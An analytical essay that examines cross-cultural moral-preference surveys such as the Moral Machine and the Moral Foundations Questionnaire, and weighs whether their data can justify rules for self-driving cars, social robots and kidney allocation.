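Suppose a survey measures how much people in two countries value purity by asking whether people should treat the body like a temple. The average strength of that value is 2 in both countries, and the slope is 1 in both. The starting point is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, where the word for "temple" has warmer associations. The average answers are then 3 and 4, so people in the second country seem to value purity more, even though the average strength is the same.

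Real surveys often fail the test. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reports only configural invariance across health professionals in California, urban France and urban China. It suggests, among other reasons, that the groups may have read the wording differently or felt different pressure to give acceptable answers. The Californians also answered only online, while professionals in France and China could answer on paper.

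Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering after excluding decisions for which visitors had opened the written description. The clusters were almost the same, so translation is unlikely to explain them. But visitors also had to interpret the pictures, and the effects were larger among those who had read the description, perhaps because some who hadn't read it misread the characters. A fuller test could treat "child or adult" and "adult or elderly person" as separate questions about age and check whether they give similar results in every country.

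The forced choice adds another ambiguity. Nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted cars to ignore sex when they could choose that option. If the same is true in Latin America, the Southern cluster's stronger preference for women may only be a difference in how people break ties.

### Differences the list can't find

Because the team used the same nine features in every country, they could find only differences in how much weight visitors gave each one. Two countries could get identical results and still disagree deeply about duties to relatives or to God.

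Kinship is a particularly awkward omission. Awad and colleagues note that their earlier work found no strong effect of making a victim the respondent's relative. But the effect could still be strong in other populations. They also suggest in their supplement that the difference between individualist and collectivist cultures has deep roots in kinship networks. If so, kinship is one of the first features a study of cultural differences should include.

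A single extra feature can change which countries look alike. In an invented example, country P is at a distance of 2 from country Q and 3 from country R on the nine standardised effects, so P looks more like Q. The researchers then add a preference for saving relatives, with standardised scores of −1 for P, 1.5 for Q and −1 for R. The new distances are:

- P to Q: √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2
- P to R: √(3² + 0²) = 3.0

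P now looks more like R. Whether this would happen with real data depends on whether the new effect follows the same pattern across countries as the old ones. Awad and colleagues found few notable correlations among the nine existing effects across countries, so there is little reason to expect a tenth to repeat the existing pattern. One new feature would probably move only countries near the edge of a cluster, but several could redraw the clusters.

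### When a questionnaire split fairness in two

Psychologists have already seen cross-cultural results change after they revised a list. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which researchers have used in dozens of cultures, originally scored people on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* says that it seems to work well in Western societies but that there is little evidence for its five-part structure elsewhere. In a study of 27 countries, researchers could not make the five-part model fit the data. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* describes more encouraging results, including metric invariance between Black and white Americans, but that comparison was within one country.

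*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, introduced a new version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Critics had complained that the old list neglected equality, and the team concluded that "fairness" combined equality, the view that people should get the same, with proportionality, the view that they should get what they have earned. The new questions include whether society would have fewer problems if everyone had the same income, and whether people who work harder should end up with more money. The team wrote 116 candidate questions, tried them out in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and eventually kept 36.

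They then surveyed 3,902 people in 19 other countries. If equality and proportionality were one value, people who scored high on one would usually score high on the other. The average correlation between the two was only 0.21. It was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47, and lowest in Belgium, at −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nobody could have seen this difference in the old scores, because they gave each person a single number for fairness.

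The explanation for the difference is less certain. Atari and colleagues report that the two values are more separate in WEIRD countries, but the supporting correlation is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.32, so it could easily be chance. They also changed the format of the questions, so splitting fairness may not fully explain why the new version performs better.

The new questionnaire doesn't make every country average comparable either. Under a common rule, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% of the starting points and slopes differ between countries. Only 5.3% of the starting points differed for care, but loyalty barely passed at 24.6% and purity failed at 39.5%. The question that varied most was about treating the body like a temple. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* nevertheless highlights purity and loyalty,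 reporting that WEIRD countries endorse them least and that both matter much more in countries such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. The loyalty result is usable, but the purity result may partly reflect how people read the questions.

Atari and colleagues recruited people to match each country's mix of ages, sexes and political views, which is a big improvement on recruiting through a viral website. But PsyPost (2024) quotes their caveat that respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". Language narrowed some samples further. The team surveyed Belgium and Switzerland only in French, although most Belgians speak Dutch and most Swiss speak German. They list Spanish as the survey language in Morocco.

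The list of moral foundations is still open. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions liberty, honour and ownership as further candidates. Adding honour could again change how cultures compare, especially if some treat it as central and others hardly think about it.

### From a viral website to a test for robots

Researchers who reuse the Moral Machine's country results differ in how much they infer from them. For the country results in their benchmark, Hu and colleagues instruct the model to answer as "a user of the Moral Machine website", which accurately describes the people in the data.

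*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) extends the results to languages. It links each language to the countries where it is official, and each country to its Moral Machine cluster. This works poorly for Spanish, because Spain is outside the Southern cluster, which contains much of Spanish-speaking Latin America.

In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) apply the results to robots, changing the question from whom to spare to whom to help first. In one of their nine scenarios, a robot must offer a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. In another, it must comfort either a child or a grandparent. They collected 57,600 decisions from four language models, all since overtaken by newer ones. They tested the models in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and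 Spanish for Mexico.

Their country scores come from the Moral Machine's own website, which rescales each effect across 117 countries:

score = (country's effect − lowest effect) / (highest effect − lowest effect)

The United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people over fewer, but Ng and Kasneci explain that visitors from all 117 countries leaned towards saving more people. Japan's score corresponds to the lowest effect, roughly 0.4, which means that Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 70% of the time. Someone who saw only the scores could wrongly conclude that they ignored how many people would die.

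Ng and Kasneci also describe 0.50 as the median country's score, but under this formula it is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries. One unusual result from a small sample could therefore shift every other country's score, but not their order, and the main test uses only the order.

That test checks whether a model favours the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person more often in countries with higher scores. Agreement was close to zero (0.086, where 1 is perfect). Models also matched the Moral Machine's pattern less closely in Chinese and Japanese than in English and Spanish.

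Ng and Kasneci say that the scores are descriptive and don't prescribe what robots should do. But they call an output "calibrated" when it follows the Moral Machine's ordering, rank departures from it by severity, and recommend audits of this kind before robots go into use. A robot that gave a chief executive and a homeless patient equal chances in every country would count as "gradient erased". To pass, it would have to favour chief executives more in some countries than in others. In practice, the audit treats the survey results as norms, though developers can still overrule them.

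The audit also depends on the answers predicting judgments outside the original survey. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that they can't verify whether the order of countries stays the same when nobody's life is at stake. They expect countries' relative positions to change only over generations, but the Moral Machine data are a single round of answers from 2016 and 2017, which can't confirm that. Correlations with inequality or the rule of law don't show whether the answers predict other judgments, because they compare national averages with national statistics. A direct test would be to ask representative samples in the four countries whom the robot should help first, with equal treatment as an option, and check whether the order of countries stays the same.

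### The strongest claim the data support

The country results are evidence about visitors from Japan or Mexico, which is a narrower claim than one about the Japanese or the Mexicans. The evidence is also better for the direction of the main preferences than for any one country's exact position. The strongest descriptive claim is therefore this:

In 2016 and 2017, visitors to the Moral Machine website had to choose whom a driverless car should kill. Visitors from a wide range of countries on average preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The nine measured preferences varied in strength between countries, and visitors from countries culturally further from the United States tended to differ more from American visitors.

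## Can the data serve as an ethical standard?

Suppose better surveys confirmed those findings for whole populations. A regulator would still have to get from what people prefer to what a car ought to do. The argument usually goes something like this:

1. When people have to choose, most want a self-driving car to spare the young over the old.
2. Their answers reflect what they value, and they represent the people whom the cars will put at risk.
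3. Ethicists disagree about whom a car should spare.
4. When ethicists disagree, a machine ought to do what most of the people affected prefer.
5. Therefore, a self-driving car ought to spare the young over the old.

The first three premises are descriptive, so evidence can support or undermine them. Premise 4 is the moral one, and a survey can't establish it. Even if everyone agreed with it, their agreement would settle the matter only for someone who already thought that agreement settles moral questions.

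Noothigattu and colleagues come close to accepting premise 4 in their case for automating ethical decisions. But they would have a car use the pooled preferences only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not specify what to do.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) discusses three possible reasons to accept premise 4: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, designers may prefer not to settle ethical questions themselves, and a crowd may judge better than any one person.

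The second reason explains why designers like the approach, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the results. The third requires a way to tell better judgments from worse ones, and Baum points out that using the crowd's own views for this would be circular. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that individuals' moral mistakes will cancel out when a system pools their answers. Pooling may cancel out mistakes that point in different directions, but it will not remove a prejudice that most people share.

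The remaining claim is that people should have a say, which can be true even if they sometimes choose badly. This claim applies better to a public consultation than to the Moral Machine. The site began as a study of people's judgments, so its visitors had little reason to think they were voting on how cars should behave.

### Can most people be wrong?

The philosopher John Harris dismissed the Moral Machine as "useless" in 2020. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) sets out his objections and answers them. Harris compares the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He says public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and personal experience, and that the Moral Machine replaced it with instant answers to something like a computer game.

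Paulo and colleagues reply that philosophers don't guarantee good moral judgment any more than majorities do. They cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgments less sensitive to order and framing. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the public and trust the experts, but it doesn't defend premise 4, because the public could be unreliable too.

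The comparison with a flat Earth also assumes that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Relativists instead hold that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the beliefs or practices of a person or group, which would make public opinion more relevant. But even a relativist would have to show that answers given in a few minutes online reflect a group's moral beliefs, so Harris's complaint about instant answers applies on either view.

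Harris also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In an English case from 1884, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to survive, and the court rejected necessity as a defence to murder. Harris concludes that nobody may program a car to kill innocent people just because the alternative is also bad.

Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that public preferences can properly influence lawmakers. They add that a sailor acts in an emergency, while a regulator can decide years ahead. But German law may excuse a drowning sailor who pushes another off a plank that can hold only one person, because it would be too much to ask anyone to sacrifice themselves. A programmer in no danger can't claim that excuse, so the rule needs some other justification.

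Hubert Etienne's objection applies more directly to surveys. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) quotes his view that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Etienne says people handle ethical dilemmas by reasoning and debating, not by voting. He also argues that a machine is not a moral agent, so letting it make ethical decisions breaks the chain of responsibility.

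But parliaments do vote on matters of life and death, usually after a debate. Etienne's first point is therefore an objection to votes without debate, and a survey could include a debate. A regulator who adopts a rule is responsible for it whether the idea came from a philosopher or a poll, though there is a risk that the regulator will blame the poll. Rigley finds Etienne's distinction between describing and prescribing compelling, but doubts his broader case against machines that make ethical decisions.

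### One crash or a rule for every crash

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques objects to the survey's questions because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone who sees a baby in a pushchair and an elderly pedestrian may feel that the car should spare the baby. But if every car in a supermarket car park followed that rule, Jaques argues, children could run about safely while cars swerved around them into elderly shoppers, who would lose access to public places.

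Other rules also look worse once every car follows them. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars hit jaywalkers in order to spare lawful pedestrians, people could be killed for a minor offence.

The car park example is exaggerated. A car with working brakes would stop for everyone, and the rule would matter only in the rare crashes where the car couldn't stop, so elderly people would probably keep shopping. But the general point holds however rare such crashes are. A question about one crash leaves out how a rule spreads risk over a population, much as a question about one kidney leaves out who gets the next kidney. A survey could state how many more children would live and how many more elderly people would die each year under each rule.

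Jaques also raises a problem that is harder to solve. If respondents are told only that one pedestrian is large and the other is fit, they have little else to go on, and the description suggests that body size is a reason to choose between them. Survey designers can reduce this effect by letting respondents reject the feature, but they can't ask about body size without bringing it up.

### Human rights and Germany's rule 9

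According to the human-rights objection, a majority is not entitled to vote away someone's equal right to life, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. If the objection is correct, Premise 4 is false whenever a popular preference conflicts with a right.

Germany has already faced such a conflict. In 2016 it set up a commission of experts in ethics, technology and law, which published rules for self-driving cars in 2017. Rule 9 bars any distinction by personal features, such as age, in unavoidable crashes. But sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences among Moral Machine visitors. If the survey measured that preference correctly, anyone who accepts premise 4 has to conclude that rule 9 is wrong about age.

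The commission may not have defied the public. Paulo and colleagues note that when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer, 61.1% of respondents chose it for children and elderly people, even when the wording mentioned killing. On that measure, most people agree with rule 9, so whether the commission defied the public depends partly on which answers a survey allowed.

The Moral Machine team does not defend premise 4. In "Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)," published in *Behavioral Scientist*, the team says nobody should translate the preferences directly into policy. It wants policymakers to use such data alongside opinion polls and public comments, for example to predict how people will react to a rule or to break a tie when experts disagree.

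The team finds a possible tie within rule 9. The commission supported general programming to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Behavioral Scientist calls this an apparent attempt to combine two contradictory opinions. The two may be compatible, because general programming can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in a crash, while offsetting sacrifices a particular person. But the rule still doesn't make clear whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, regrets that citizens had no chance to give their views, especially where the specialists disagreed.

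This use of the data is much more reasonable than the one premise 4 would allow, but it still needs the moral premise that public preferences should count when experts are divided. Someone also has to decide which disagreements are ties. The team has not always been so modest, since Awad and Dsouza also co-wrote the paper in which Noothigattu and colleagues proposed their voting system.

Public acceptance gives policymakers a separate reason to look at the data. If human drivers cause more deaths than self-driving cars, an unpopular rule could lead to more deaths by making people refuse to use the cars. But the same reasoning applies to any preference that enough customers hold, including a prejudice. Regulators can use the data to estimate the harm an unpopular rule might cause, but not to show that the public is right.

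The rights objection has limits too, because it rules out some policies but doesn't determine which of the rest to adopt. Paulo and colleagues point out that treating people equally could mean ignoring their personal features or choosing at random. Random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone wants. They also suggest that European states' duty to protect life might require a car to save one person when the alternative is to let two die. Public opinion can reasonably inform some of the decisions that a regulator who takes rights seriously must still make.

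Someone who wants cars to spare the young can also argue that age differs from race. Everyone who lives long enough benefits from such a rule when young and is disadvantaged by it when old, so it need not treat anyone worse over a whole lifetime. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't cover people who are already old when the cars arrive, because they would be disadvantaged without ever having benefited.

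### What removing a feature assumes

Anyone who wants a survey to be the whole ethical standard faces a dilemma. Designers who drop a feature because people's preferences about it would be wrong are relying on a moral standard that the survey did not supply. If they can judge those preferences without a survey, they may be asked why they need one to judge the others. But if they drop nothing, a rule based on the survey may turn prejudice into policy.

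One response is to let the public decide what to remove, as Freedman and colleagues did when they asked people which facts a kidney policy should ignore. This seems to work as long as most people reject the prejudice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that the vast majority of their participants thought race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, though they warn that another sample might disagree. If most people in another sample wanted race to count, designers would have to put it in the rule or overrule the majority. Designers who would overrule the majority have a standard of their own, even if they never need to use it.

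It is better to say openly that the survey is only part of the standard. Voters in a referendum likewise choose only within the limits set by their constitution. Designers might need a survey even if they know that some preferences are wrong, because the principle that race must not count, for example, doesn't determine how many years on the waiting list should outweigh one dependent child. The drawback is that designers have to defend the limits with arguments and apply them consistently.

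### Correcting ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to keep people's judgments but correct the errors in them. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. They want an AI system to predict what that surgeon would have decided if informed, rational and impartial. Philosophers call someone who judges under those conditions an ideal observer.

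The idea of predicting corrected opinions has a precedent in US law. In 1976 Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that research published the same year confirmed this, and they think similar methods could work for kidney allocation.

They suggest measuring the effect of ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing whether their judgments change. Researchers could measure confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features and checking whether the weight on any one feature shifts. They would test for bias by hiding the features that most people say should not count, then looking for proxies for those features.

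Their best argument is that this method holds people to their own standards. Most people criticise others for judging out of ignorance or prejudice, so they can't easily object when someone corrects the same faults in their own judgments. The method is most convincing when it corrects ignorance. Suppose a respondent marks down a patient who used to drink heavily, believing that alcohol destroyed the patient's kidneys, then learns that it didn't. If the respondent considers this relevant and changes the answer, the new answer better reflects the respondent's values.

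Confusion is harder to identify. Someone who gives dependents more weight when a profile lists nine features may be confused, or may have noticed a fact that makes dependents matter more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it might be difficult to tell which.

Bias is the hardest case because the researchers' definition of it already contains a moral judgment. They call a decision biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that "should not affect the moral judgment or decision". In practice, the survey respondents decide by majority which features those are, and the researchers edit the list, merge similar answers and may add features from ethical theory. The researchers would then check the edited list with new respondents, which can catch editing mistakes but not a prejudice that both groups of respondents share.

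Almost all their participants, for example, thought that age should affect who gets a kidney, while rule 9 treats age as an unacceptable reason to choose between people in a crash. The two cases differ, since age can affect how long a kidney will help someone. But if someone thinks that favouring the young is a prejudice in both cases, the method won't remove it, because most respondents approve of it and the method can remove only the prejudices that people disown.

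Baum doubts that idealising people's views always improves them. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks the common-sense view that Benatar presumably started from was better, but he has to rely on a moral view of his own to say so. Any claim that corrected judgments are better has the same difficulty, unless "better" only means closer to what the person would accept on reflection.

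Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat corrected judgments as evidence of whether an act is right, without claiming that the judgments make it right, and they want the doctor to make the final decision. If the AI disagreed with the surgeon, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or consult an ethics committee. The proposal is sensible as a second opinion but less suitable as a substitute for a public vote, because a corrected judgment is a prediction that nobody has endorsed. Where there is time, researchers should give people the missing information and ask them again.

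### What averaging does to a minority

Even if every individual judgment were sound, a designer would still have to combine them into one rule. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights across people's models. They prove that, with the kind of model they use, the option with the highest score under the averaged weights is an acceptable winner under many common voting rules. This spares the designer from choosing among those rules, but the averaging largely determines the outcome before any vote takes place.

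*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* shows how averaging people's preferences can be unfair to a minority. Suppose three-quarters of the public rank kidney patients only by life expectancy, and one-quarter rank them only by number of dependents. The two groups' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average across the public is (0.75, 0.25). The groups disagree when one patient has a longer life expectancy and the other has more dependents. In those cases, the averaged rule picks the minority's choice only if the difference in dependents is more than three times the difference in life expectancy, with both measured on a common scale.

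If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's share of these disputes is:

angle between the averaged and majority weights / angle between the minority and majority weights = 18.4° / 90° ≈ 20%

A quarter of the people therefore win only a fifth of the disputes. Their share shrinks if the groups are further apart. If the minority also wanted to favour patients with a shorter life expectancy, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5), the angle between the groups would be 150° and the minority would win about 9% of disputes. If the designer left dependents off the feature list in the first example, the minority could not express its view, and every dispute would go to the patient with the longer life expectancy.

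People could also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. The paper proves that whenever both groups settle on strategies that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. This matters less for a one-off survey in which respondents don't know how others will answer.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone answers honestly. Using the weights of one randomly chosen respondent gives the minority its 25% chance, but leaves a life-and-death policy to luck.

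The mathematics doesn't show that 25% is the right share. Many people think it is fair for a quarter of the voters to lose outright in a yes-or-no referendum. Others would say that a permanent minority should sometimes get its way. A designer who averages the weights takes a position between these two, perhaps without noticing.

### Decisions that designers can't hand over

Baum groups such decisions into *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are), and *aggregation* (how to combine them). Designers can't leave these decisions to the process, because it can't start without them. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

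Decisions about standing can exclude many people. Surveys of adults leave out everyone under 15, about a quarter of the world's population. People not yet born can't answer any survey, although today's rules may affect them.

A designer who works with country averages also has to decide whether to count people or countries. If each country's list of weights in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* counted as one vote, a person in a small country would have far more influence than a person in India. If votes were weighted by population, a few large countries could decide the result. The data can't show which is fairer. Both methods would also be limited to the same 24 features, with no way to add others by vote.

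The way people's views are measured can also change the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would go fast, while a car that followed her stated view of how she should drive would save energy. Either method could reasonably be said to measure her true view. The feature list is also part of the measurement, because it determines which of her views the survey can detect.

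Baum concludes that designers who follow society's views still face ethical decisions much like those involved in choosing the machine's ethics themselves. That is true, but designers who publish their decisions and let others challenge them leave more to the public than designers who write the rule themselves. Similarly, a government that decides who can vote has a lot of influence over an election but does not choose the winner.

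### When survey data could carry some weight

Take a kidney programme that has to decide how much waiting time should count against expected years of life with the new kidney. Public answers could give it a reason to prefer one rule over another under these conditions:

1. The law and patients' rights permit all the rules under consideration.
2. The respondents represent the people the rule will affect, including patients, and they know that their answers may influence policy.
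3. The survey lets people reject a feature, ask for equal treatment or name a missing fact, and the designers publish a record of exclusions.
4. Respondents see what each rule would do to the whole group of patients, and have time to discuss it.
5. The result holds up when the researchers change the feature list, the wording and the method of aggregation in reasonable ways.
6. A body that patients can hold to account makes the decision, explains it and reviews it later.

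If all six conditions held and a large majority wanted waiting time to count for more, the programme would have a good reason to make that change. Evidence that the change would lead to the loss of many years of life could still outweigh that reason. The data could also give some reason for the change if a condition only partly held. A survey without discussion, for example, might still reveal a concern that the programme had overlooked.

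Some people would reject even this limited role. Utilitarians would care about the answers only as far as they affected people's welfare, and would oppose a popular rule if the years of life lost outweighed its benefits. People who think every patient has an equal claim might insist on a lottery whatever the majority said. Strict majoritarians would object to the first condition, because it lets courts and constitutions take some questions away from the public. Etienne would probably object to any rule that left the final ethical decision to a machine.

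Others might accept the result without thinking it morally correct. Paulo and colleagues mention philosophers who think moral preferences are so diverse, and so likely to stay that way, that society should look for a political solution instead of a moral one. On this view, a patient who thinks dependents should count could still accept a rule that ignores them, because the process was fair. It is much harder to ask for that acceptance from a patient who was never allowed to say that dependents mattered.
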